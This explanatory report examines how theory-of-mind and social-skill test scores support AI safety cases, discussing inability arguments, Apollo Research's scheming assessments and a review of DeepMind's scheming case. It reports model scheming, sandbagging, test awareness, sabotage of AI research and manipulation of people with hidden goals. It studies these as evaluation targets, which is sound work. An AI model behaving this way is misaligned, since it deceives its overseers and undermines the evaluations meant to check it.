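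| TactfulToM (white lies) | 45.8% | 49.4% | 46.6% | 50.8% |
| SocialIQA (everyday situations) | 74.5% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Every score rose, but by very different amounts. The large gain on *SimpleToM* probably reflects a new habit more than a new ability. Training may have taught the small models to check what each character has seen, since GPT-5 went from 74 to 99 per cent on the same questions when the researchers added a prompt about the character's mental state. Scores on white lies and everyday situations rose by less than 5 points. The 8B model's gain on motives is partly due to a low starting score in the table. That score was 68.8 per cent, but the model scored 79.3 before training with its reasoning switched off.

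The gains also do not show that learning one skill improved another. The 700 training questions cover beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal communication, so the models may have learned several skills separately. Since the main comparison includes only social benchmarks, the gains may not be specific to social reasoning.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used narrower training sets and got a very different result. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on Hi-ToM, on conversations that characters join and leave (FANToM), on machine-written stories designed to be difficult (ExploreToM), and on combinations of these. No copy was trained on OpenToM. The rows below show the untrained model reasoning step by step and the copies trained on a single set.

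| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% |

Each copy improved greatly on its own set and got worse on the other two, sometimes only slightly. All of these sets are largely about who believes what, so the training did not carry over even within one skill. It also did not carry over when only the question format changed. The copy trained on FANToM learned to answer that set's false-belief questions, but it scored 40.9 per cent at listing the characters who knew something in the same conversations, compared with 43.0 for the untrained model.

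Even apparent carry-over can be misleading. A copy trained on first-, second- and third-order beliefs scored 94.2 per cent on fourth-order questions it had never seen, but only 73.3 per cent on first-order ones, which should be easier for a model that had learned to reason about beliefs. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had learned regularities in the story templates. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that a model with only 0.5 billion parameters similarly rose from 23.8 to 85.8 per cent on untrained fourth-order questions. In that study, training on theory of mind neither raised nor lowered scores on 1,319 school mathematics problems. This suggests that the gains did not come from better general reasoning, although a shortcut specific to the templates would also leave mathematics scores unchanged.

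Wu and colleagues may have seen wider gains because their training questions were more varied. Training that rewarded only the final answer still produced about four-fifths of the larger model's average gain and half of the smaller one's, so the rewards for good reasoning were not the only cause. But the two studies also used different base models, and no one has tested the effect of changing only the questions.

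A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one model, each on a different skill. One copy could practise questions about false beliefs, another questions about outdated photographs, and the third questions about the contents of boxes. Researchers would then test all three on irony and faux pas, in formats none had practised. If the false-belief copy improved more than the others, it would have carried over something it learned about minds. If all three improved equally, the benefit would come from learning to keep track of a changing scene.

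## What do safety cases assume when they cite social test scores?

A developer who cites low social test scores as evidence that a model is safe assumes either that the tests cover every skill the harm would require, or that a model that does badly on the tested skills will also do badly on the untested ones. The second assumption holds only if scores on different social skills are correlated, and no one has yet shown how strongly they are.

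### From tests to a claim of inability

The inability argument in a safety case is that a model cannot do the harmful thing. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe four steps developers usually follow to build this argument. They write about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, but the same steps apply to other harms. For example, a developer might use them to show that a model could not outbargain an experienced buyer.

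1. The developer lists the capabilities that bargaining requires and draws a graph of how they depend on each other. For example, predicting which offers the buyer will accept depends on knowing what she believes the goods are worth.
2. The developer chooses tasks that measure these capabilities.
3. The developer runs the tasks and turns each result into a probability that the model can do that task.
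4. The developer combines these into a single probability that the model could outbargain the buyer.

Balesni and colleagues note that evaluators rarely draw the graph or write down the probabilities. Readers of the safety case then see scores and a conclusion, and have to work out how the scores led to the conclusion.

The argument also depends on four assumptions. The list of capabilities must be complete. The tasks must be realistic enough to predict what the model will do in use. The testers must bring out something close to the model's best performance, a process evaluators call elicitation. The tasks must cover every capability on the list, unless poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on tests of the capabilities left out.

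That exception relies on the capabilities sharing underlying factors, and Balesni and colleagues warn that ability on one task often doesn't transfer to a related task in any simple way. The exception is still appealing because writing a good test for every capability takes a lot of work.

### What a low score predicts

Suppose a developer tests three social skills and leaves out a fourth. Suppose also that scores on all four load equally on one factor and are normally distributed across models, and that a model is dangerous if it scores more than one standard deviation above average on the fourth skill. Without any test results, the chance that a model is dangerous is 16 per cent.

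A new model then scores one standard deviation below average on the three tests combined. If the combined score has a correlation of *r* with the fourth skill, we should expect the model's fourth score to be around −*r*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). The chance that the model is dangerous is therefore

P(*Z* > (1 + *r*) ÷ √(1 − *r*²)), where *Z* is a standard normal variable

If each loading is 0.8, *r* is 0.73 and a low score reduces the chance to about half a per cent, which nearly rules out the danger. If each loading is 0.3, *r* is 0.14 and the chance is still 12 per cent, so the same score hardly changes the estimate.

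The shared factor does not have to be social for this to work, since general ability would serve just as well.

We can't tell from language models' published scores which possibility is closer to the truth. The main correlation, between theory of mind and pragmatics, is between average scores and comes from a mix of small and large open models, while a safety case is usually about a single frontier model.

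A new model can also depart from the pattern of earlier ones if its developer trains it differently. When Sarangi and Salam trained a small model on one belief benchmark, its scores on two others did not reflect how much it had improved on the first.

An inability argument does not need correlations between test scores if the harm strictly requires the tested skill. For example, a model that cannot read cannot bargain by email. But social tests probably do not measure requirements this strict. In Slater and colleagues' study, GPT-5 usually acted successfully even in tasks where it had failed the question version.

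### The assessment of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in August 2024, includes an early safety assessment that used theory-of-mind tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for scheming, gave GPT-4o 14 tasks. Some were sets of questions, and in others the model acted as an agent, taking a series of actions to reach a goal.

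| Area | Kind of task | Number of tasks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself | Questions | 3 | Moderate |
| Explicit theory of mind | Questions | 1 | Strong |
| Reasoning about itself | Agent | 5 | Weak |
| Applied theory of mind | Agent | 4 | Weak |
| Reasoning about itself and others together | Simple agent | 1 (33 scenarios) | Weak |

A model earned a "strong" rating if it passed at least half of the tasks in an area at the hardest level. It earned "moderate" for passing at the medium level and "weak" for passing only at the easy level. Apollo concluded from all the results that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. The weak ratings on the agent tasks were the main support for this conclusion, since GPT-4o was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs.

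Averaging GPT-4o's two ratings would have hidden the difference between them. Suppose "weak" counts as 1 point, "moderate" as 2 and "strong" as 3. GPT-4o then gets 3 for explicit theory of mind and 1 for applied, which averages to 2, or "moderate". A model with the opposite ratings, poor at answering questions about beliefs but good at using them, would also average 2, but Apollo's reason for thinking GPT-4o safe would not apply to it.

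The average also depends on what the developer counts. If each task counts equally, GPT-4o's score for theory of mind is (3 + 4 × 1) ÷ 5 = 1.4, which is closer to "weak". A developer who cited only the question-answering result would report "strong".

The separate ratings are more informative than an average, but they come from very few tasks. Explicit theory of mind was tested with a single set of questions, and applied theory of mind with four tasks. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of passing each of four hard tasks, independently of the others. It would pass at least two, and so earn "strong", about 52 per cent of the time, which means the rating would depend largely on chance.

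Elicitation is a bigger problem for the conclusion. OpenAI notes that Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort to bring out the model's abilities, so GPT-4o may have been capable of more than it showed. This matters especially for applied theory of mind, because a simple reminder greatly improved GPT-4o's predictions of behaviour on *SimpleToM*. A reminder might have helped less on Apollo's tasks, which were different, but a weak rating without one is not strong evidence that GPT-4o lacked the ability.

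### Conclusions from reading tests alone

Some safety researchers have drawn conclusions about scheming using only questions about stories, without agent tasks. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) tested open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral at three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions were about what a character knows, the next about a character's state of mind, and the hardest about what one character believes about another's state of mind. Newer models understood the text better, but accuracy fell as the questions about minds became harder. From this, they concluded that none of the models was capable of the reasoning that scheming requires.

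The scores only weakly support that conclusion. Aoshima and Akiyama themselves point out that someone who can follow the minds of characters in a story may not be able to do the same in a live exchange. The opposite can also happen, which is more worrying for an inability argument. GPT-5, for example, acted successfully after failing the questions. Fine-tuning also tended to lower the models' scores on the harder questions. It may have weakened their reasoning about minds or only changed how they answer, as with GPT-4's caution on the faux pas test.

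*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that theory-of-mind scores below a preset threshold could help support a claim that a model cannot manipulate people. It also cautions that strengths in other areas can make up for weak theory of mind.

### From component skills to whole behaviours

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises the assessments Apollo has contributed to developers' system cards. Theory of mind appears in only the first two, for GPT-4o in August 2024 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini five weeks later. From the o1 assessment in December 2024 onwards, the summaries describe whole behaviours, such as deception, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). For GPT-5, in August 2025, Apollo ran 26 evaluations of whether the model could take covert or deceptive actions and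 whether it tended to.

The first two assessments show how soon a finding of inability can go out of date. Apollo used 14 tasks of the same kinds both times, but found that o1-preview did have the basic capabilities for simple forms of scheming. In *SimpleToM*, the two models did equally well on questions about what a character knows, but o1-preview was far better at predicting what the character will do, which may be part of what changed. A safety case that cited only the scores on what a character knows would not have shown this difference.

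When researchers test a whole behaviour, they do not need to list the skills behind it or know how those skills combine. If a model makes up for poor reading of emotions with good planning, its result already includes that. However, they still have to assume that a model that fails in the tested scenarios would also fail in others. Working out which situations the tests miss could be as hard as working out which skills they miss, since the models in *Social Arena* ranked differently in romance, friendship and conflict.

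Tests of whole behaviours also give misleading results if a model recognises them as tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research found signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark showed awareness of being tested more often than any other model it had studied.

The conclusions have changed along with the tests. In December 2025, Apollo still judged that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. Two months later, it found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than people. Its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, from April and July 2026, report no evidence of a substantially higher risk than in the models it used for comparison. This is weaker than a finding of inability, because it is reassuring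 only if those earlier models were safe.

### Eleven tests or three?

Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The company argued that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini did poorly on tests of both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines this argument. Neither capability is purely social, but the reviewers' objections apply equally to theory-of-mind tests.

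One objection is that the tests cover too little. Google DeepMind's own account of situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and their use, applying those facts, and looking for new information. The reviewers found no argument that the tests cover all three. The tests also mostly run within a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds over many conversations.

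The other objection is that the number of tests overstates the evidence. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depend on the model realising that it cannot finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers estimate that the eleven amount to about three distinct tests. The five stealth tests also overlap. The reviewers judge that only two of them meaningfully support the claim, and that one measures persuasion more than stealth.

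An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model that lacks awareness is twice as likely to fail a test as one that has it, and we start with even odds. Each independent failure doubles the odds that the model lacks awareness, so eleven failures make them 2,048 to 1, a probability of 99.95 per cent. But if nine of the eleven tests are versions of the same test and we count them as one, there are only three independent failures, and the odds are 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. Counting the nine versions separately makes a one-in-nine chance of being wrong look like one in two thousand.

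Barrett and colleagues chose not to give probabilities of this kind because they would be highly subjective. They judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini doesn't reliably do what these tests measure, but only weakly support the broader claim that it lacks the awareness or stealth that would matter in real use.

Overlap also makes it harder to use correlations between tests to justify leaving skills out. Nine versions of one test would correlate strongly because they resemble each other, so the correlations would not be evidence of a shared factor behind awareness in general. Benchmarks such as OpenToM or Hi-ToM have the same problem, because they contain many stories built on a few templates. To support a prediction about untested skills, a developer needs tests that differ in content and format and still give similar results.

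### How much rests on inability

Inability is usually one of several arguments in a safety case. Balesni and colleagues break down the risk from scheming as follows:

risk = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it does)

A model's inability to scheme can lower the first term. Training it to have the intended goals can lower the second. Inability to do serious harm can lower the third, as can monitoring and other safeguards. Balesni and colleagues present the formula as a way to organise the reasoning, because current estimates of the probabilities would very likely be wrong.

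The formula shows why a missed skill can matter more than it seems to. Suppose a developer estimates the three terms at 5, 10 and 10 per cent (invented figures), for a risk of 0.05 per cent. If the tests missed a skill that raises the first term to 50 per cent, the risk is 0.5 per cent, ten times as high. If the skill also makes the model better at causing harm, raising the third term to 50 per cent, the risk is 2.5 per cent, fifty times the original estimate. An ability to predict how people will react could plausibly affect both the first and third terms.

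Anthropic, the developer of Claude, issued a *Risk Report* in August 2026 that has a similar structure. Its section on misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend) makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later ones concern how likely misalignment is and how well safeguards would work. One limitation the company lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

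In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing.

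If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the other arguments would offer limited protection had the company underestimated what its models can do. Errors in measuring capabilities would then be serious, including errors about social skills that the tests leave out. This does not mean that the company relied on theory-of-mind scores.

### The case for testing component skills

Tests of single skills are still useful, partly because they are easy to run. A set of questions about beliefs needs no human participants, and developers can run it many times on an unfinished model. Direct tests of persuasion, like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, can take thousands of conversations with people.

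Tests of component skills also take few enough resources to run early and regularly. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing models at regular steps in general capability, so that an unexpected drop or plateau stands out as a possible sign of sandbagging. Component tests suit this schedule well. They can also give early warning, because a model may become good at predicting people's behaviour before it can use that ability over a long task.

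Component tests can also help explain a result. If a model fails a long task involving other people, the failure alone doesn't show whether it misjudged them or planned badly. Apollo's separate ratings for GPT-4o at least showed that it could answer questions about beliefs, so a complete inability to reason about minds was not the explanation.

A developer can also treat these tests as one piece of evidence among several, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The company measured persuasion directly by comparing the model's articles and conversations with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk from persuasion as medium. This test required no assumption about which social skills persuasion depends on. OpenAI also set the model's overall risk rating at the highest of its four category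 ratings, so low ratings for hacking, biological threats and autonomy could not lower the overall rating.

This is a good defence of using component tests as warnings, but a weaker defence of citing them as reassurance. A rise in a score is a reason to look more closely even if the tests cover only a few skills, while a low score is reassuring only if it predicts the skills they leave out. Developers may also have no low score to cite for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.7 got nearly all of the belief stories in *CoMMET* right, so a developer arguing that such a model is incapable of some social harm would have to point to something else it still cannot do.

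## How should social test results be combined for a safety case?

The right way to combine social test results depends on what the developer is claiming. A developer who claims a model cannot do some harm should usually look at its highest scores, and one who claims it is good enough for a social role should look at its lowest. An average suits neither claim, and no way of combining scores can account for an untested skill.

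### From a tested skill to an untested one

Suppose a developer has tested how well a model tracks beliefs, but not how well it reads emotions, and the model scores one standard deviation below average. How likely is it to be at least one standard deviation above average at reading emotions?

The table gives the answer for a range of correlations, assuming normally distributed scores as in the previous section's example. It also covers the opposite case, in which a model does well on beliefs and the developer hopes it is at least average on emotions.

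| Correlation between the skills | Weak on the tested skill (−1), but strong on the untested one (above +1) | Strong on the tested skill (+1), but below average on the untested one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 13.4% | 46.0% |
| 0.3 | 8.6% | 37.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 28.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% | 16.3% |

Even at a correlation of 0.7, where a hidden strength is very unlikely, about one strong model in six would have a hidden weakness. Published correlations don't show which row applies.

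The normal distribution is an assumption. If some models have acquired a skill and others have not, the scores may form two clusters, and the table could be badly wrong about the strongest models.

The result also depends on which models are used to define "average". Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70 on the untested skill. That score is one standard deviation above average among all open models, if their mean is 50 and their standard deviation is 20, but only average among frontier models with a mean of 70. A frontier model one standard deviation below its peers' average on the tested skill would then have a 16.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, even with a correlation of 0.7 between the two skills. The correlation may also be lower among frontier models, since they differ less in size and general ability.

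### Mean, minimum, maximum or profile

Two hypothetical models have scores for belief, intention, irony and distress (noticing that someone is upset). Model A scores 80 on all four, while Model B scores 95 on the first three and 35 on distress.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 80 |
| Weighted mean, distress counts 40% | 80 | 71 |
| Weighted mean, distress counts 10% | 80 | 89 |
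| Geometric mean | 80 | 74 |
| Minimum | 80 | 35 |
| Maximum | 80 | 95 |

The models have the same mean score because B's strengths make up for its weakness. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for statisticians who build country rankings, calls this compensability. It points out that the weights in a weighted mean are rates of exchange rather than measures of importance. If distress counts 40 per cent and the other skills 20 each, one point on distress is worth two points on irony. A developer who chooses these weights therefore decides how much skill at irony makes up for failing to notice distress.

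The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, penalises low scores more than a simple average does. For model B, one more point on distress raises the mean about as much as 2.7 more points on irony (95 ÷ 35). But a strong skill can still offset a weak one. When that is unacceptable, the OECD recommends a method that does not allow it.

A safety case that claims a model is competent should usually rely on the model's lowest test score. A crisis-line chatbot has to notice distress, and being good at irony does not help a caller whose distress it missed. Model A may be good enough for the job, while Model B is not.

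Whether test scores support a claim that a model cannot cause a harm depends on how the harm uses the skills. If a model could manipulate people with any one of the four, its maximum score matters, and B is the more worrying model. If the harm required all four, B's score of 35 would be reassuring. But a developer would have to show that B could not make up for failing to notice distress, for example by asking people how they feel or by choosing a victim who says they are distressed. Without that evidence, using the maximum is safer.

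Both rules require the skill scores to be on a common scale. In *CogToM*, nearly every model scored lowest on perspective-taking, so a model's lowest raw score would mostly reflect how hard those questions are. Developers could instead set a threshold for each skill in advance, based on what the role or the harm requires. A model would count as competent if it passed every threshold for the role, and as incapable of the harm only if it stayed below every threshold for the harm.

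The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high, and the lowest too low. If a model's true score is 80 on each of four tests, and each result has a standard error of 5 points, the highest result will average about 85 and the lowest about 75. With 20 tests, they will average about 89 and 71. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which estimates the best performance available from a group of models, corrects for this kind of overestimate. In a safety case, both errors err on the side of caution, since they make a model look more dangerous or less competent than it is. The developer can check an extreme score by retesting that skill with new questions.

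A similar choice arises within a single skill. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared more than twenty models on questions worded in five equivalent ways. In about half of the pairs of models with nearly equal averages, which one looked better depended on whether one success in five was enough or all five were required.

Two models can both average 50 per cent on a test if one has a 50 per cent chance of success on every attempt and the other always succeeds on half of the questions and never on the rest. If attempts are independent, the first succeeds at least once in five tries on 97 per cent of questions, but succeeds all five times on only 3 per cent. For the second, both figures are 50 per cent. A fraudster who can keep rewording a request needs only one success, so the first model is the greater risk. For a crisis line, success on all five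 tries is the more relevant figure, because callers need a good answer however they phrase the question.

The full profile keeps all this information, so a reader can apply whichever rule suits the claim. But someone still has to decide which scores matter and how high they should be.

### Why internal consistency does not justify a total

Researchers often defend a total score by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the parts of a test agree. For *k* tests with equal variances and an average correlation of ρ, it is

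α = *k*ρ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Adding tests raises Cronbach's alpha even when the tests are no more closely related. If the average correlation between tests is only 0.1, alpha is 0.31 for 4 tests and 0.69 for 20. With 21 tests it reaches 0.70, the lowest acceptable value that Tavakol and Dennick (2011) found in the literature for *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*.

Alpha can be high even when the tests measure two unrelated skills. Suppose ten tests of belief tracking correlate with one another at 0.5, as do ten tests of reading tone, but the two sets are uncorrelated. The average correlation over all 190 pairs is then 0.24, which gives an alpha of 0.86. Yet a model's scores on the belief tests would not help predict how well it reads tone.

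Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, explain that alpha is a lower bound on the reliability of a total score and does not show how many factors contribute to it. A reliable total can still be a poor predictor of performance on a new test. If 20 tests and a new one all correlate with each other at 0.1, the average of the 20 correlates at only 0.26 with the new test. A model that scored one standard deviation below average on the 20 tests combined would still have about a 10 per cent chance of scoring at least one standard deviation above average on the new one.

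### A composite built by experts

*NICE*, a Chinese benchmark from May 2026, is one of the most careful attempts to build a composite measure of social skills. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of skills from theories of human social intelligence and interviews with ten experts. Sixteen experts then rated the skills, and five discussed the disputed ones. The final version has 11 dimensions in four categories: norms, interaction, cognition and experience.

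Two psychology researchers wrote or adapted 137 questions, and 12 other people checked them. Each question describes a situation and offers three responses to rank from best to worst. A model gets credit only if its whole ranking matches the experts', so random guessing scores 17 per cent. One question about a first meeting includes the option of bowing at 180 degrees, which about 71 per cent of people ranked worst. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the best response but ranked the bow second, so they got no credit.

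Five frontier models averaged 0.751, compared with 0.704 for 14 university-educated Chinese adults. The table shows the weight the experts gave each dimension and the average scores.

| Dimension | Weight | Questions | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social understanding and insight | 22% | 12 | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| Communication | 16% | 12 | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Social perception | 14% | 12 | 78.9% | 66.7% |
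| Using emotional information | 11% | 12 | 95.6% | 82.7% |
| Learning by observation | 8% | 12 | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Learning from feedback | 8% | 12 | 78.9% | 68.5% |
| Managing relationships | 5% | 13 | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Self-consistency | 5% | 12 | 72.2% | 58.3% |
| Sociocultural knowledge | 4% | 12 | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| Social responsibility | 4% | 12 | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Moral and ethical intelligence | 3% | 16 | 71.7% | 73.2% |

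All five models did worst on communication, which includes keeping a long conversation consistent and matching the other person's rhythm. People also did worst on it, so the models' low scores are partly due to hard questions. The models' shortfall of 9 points is about the value of one question out of 12. Qi and colleagues found it barely significant, but they counted three runs of each model as separate test-takers, and the runs usually gave the same result. If each model counts once, a *t*-test gives a *p* value of about 0.06.

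The models' rankings are better evidence that communication is a separate skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored highest overall but lowest on communication, while Claude Opus 4.7 came last overall and first on communication. Across the five models, the two scores correlate at about −0.95. But this correlation comes from only five models and 12 questions, and the researchers singled out communication after seeing the results on all 11 dimensions.

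The benchmark divides communication into six narrower abilities, with about two questions for each. Claude got every question on long conversations right and every question on non-verbal communication wrong, while Qwen3.6-Plus did the reverse. These results suggest where to test further, but there are too few questions to establish a strength or a weakness.

### What the weights rest on

The weights in *NICE* come from the judgements of nine experts, who compared the parts of the framework in pairs and said how much more important one was than the other. The researchers then checked whether each expert's judgements were consistent. For example, an expert who thinks understanding is twice as important as communication, and communication three times as important as moral judgement, should think understanding is about six times as important as moral judgement. Seven of the nine experts were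 consistent enough, and the researchers used only their answers.

Consistent opinions can still be wrong, and no one appears to have checked whether the weighted score predicts how models behave with real users. The weights also reflect what the experts thought made up social intelligence, which may differ from what matters for safety. Moral and ethical intelligence counts for 3 per cent of the score, so a model that got every moral question wrong and everything else right would score 97 per cent. Social responsibility, which includes protecting private information, counts for 4 per cent.

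Leaving out the weights does not avoid the problem, because the unweighted average counts every question equally. Moral judgement has a weight of 12 per cent only because the researchers kept 16 questions about it. Similarly, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from different benchmarks on one scale, notes that splitting a benchmark in two would in effect double its weight.

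In *NICE*, the weights do not change the order of the five models, but they increase Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5 from 0.2 points to 2.1. If communication counted for 40 per cent, as it might for a customer service role, Claude would tie with GPT-5.5. The order is less stable in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which measures how models affect people's wellbeing. Weighting the benchmarks equally changed part of the ranking, and leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed the order of two models on positive behaviour.

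Qi and colleagues present *NICE* as a diagnostic tool and warn against treating its total score as an endorsement for sensitive uses such as companionship. Its questions are short written scenes set mostly in Chinese culture, so a developer would need other evidence to support use in long conversations or other countries.

### Stating what a test covers

In *Theory Trace Card* (January 2026), Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues proposed a short form to accompany any social test. They were responding to failures such as Tessa, which an American eating-disorder charity withdrew in 2023 after the chatbot gave users advice on losing weight. They argue that researchers often name a test after a broad ability, such as empathy, but measure only one part of it.

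The form has four parts. This is a shortened version of the card they wrote for Michal Kosinski's false-belief test:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theory | Theory of mind, consisting of tracking beliefs and tracking emotions |
| Components exercised | Tracking beliefs |
| Task and scoring | Short stories with matched controls; a model passes a scenario only if it answers every question correctly |
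| Inference and limitations | Supports claims about tracking beliefs; short texts only, no cues such as gaze, and possible cultural bias |

The card makes it easy to see that the test omits tracking emotions, which the theory includes. It also separates three inferences that a single score combines: from answers to a score, from these questions to others of the same kind, and from the test to behaviour elsewhere. A safety case depends on the third, which is usually the hardest to support.

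What counts as an omission depends on the theory. The false-belief test covers one of the two components on this card, but it would cover one of seven categories under the ATOMS taxonomy. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues accept that two people may fill in the same card differently, and they think this is useful because it makes disagreements explicit. They don't claim that a card can show which theory is right.

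For a safety case, the form also needs to include how well the tested component predicts the untested ones, and in which models. Without this, a reader knows that nobody tested emotion tracking but can't tell how much that matters.

### The case for a single number

A single number makes it easy to compare many models, or two versions of one model, and a developer has to make one decision about release. An average is also less noisy than one test's score. If four tests each have a standard error of 6 points and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 3 points. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives this reason for pooling benchmarks: each may be faulty, but many together should give a better estimate of the ability behind them.

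Pooling test scores reduces errors only if the errors differ from test to test. Averaging twenty false-belief tests would give a precise measure of false-belief reasoning, but it wouldn't show whether the model notices distress. If a habit of assuming that characters are ignorant raises the model's score on all twenty tests, it will raise the average too.

The better argument for a single number is that language models' scores on non-social benchmarks share a large general factor. If that factor also explains most of the differences in social skill, an average would predict untested skills fairly well. But a developer who relies on this should measure general ability with a broad set of benchmarks, show how well it predicts each social skill, and report where the model departs from the prediction. An average can mislead, since the models with the best totals in *NICE* had the worst communication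 scores.

A total score is useful for tracking progress and choosing which models to examine first. A developer can make a single release decision without one by checking each skill against its threshold.

### What to report

A safety case that cites social tests should contain four things.

1. **Scores by skill.** Each score needs its margin of error, the number of distinct questions and the scoring rule. Readers also need other models' scores on the same test. All nine models in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, scored unevenly across 12 competencies, but this could happen just because some competencies are harder than others.
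2. **Correlations among comparable models.** The developer should say which models it used, how many were independent and how precise the correlations are. If it has no correlations for models like its own, it should not assume that a low score on one skill makes another unlikely.
3. **The untested skills, by name.** "We did not test whether the model notices distress" is more useful than a general statement that the tests have limits. For each missing skill, the developer should explain why the claim holds without it.
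4. **A direct test of the behaviour at issue.** If the claim is that a model cannot manipulate people, the developer should measure whether it changes what people believe and do.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a test of this last kind, on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and decided whether to commit some of their bonus payment.

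Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one area do not predict results in the others well. The cards were unusually persuasive in health, which may explain part of the difference. The study also tested only one model, so it cannot show whether models that manipulate well in finance tend to do so in health.

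The study shows why a developer should measure the effect of manipulative remarks instead of just counting them. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers told it to use them, and 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the hidden goal. The effects on people did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. A developer of a financial adviser should therefore test how the model affects people's investment choices in the countries where it will be used.
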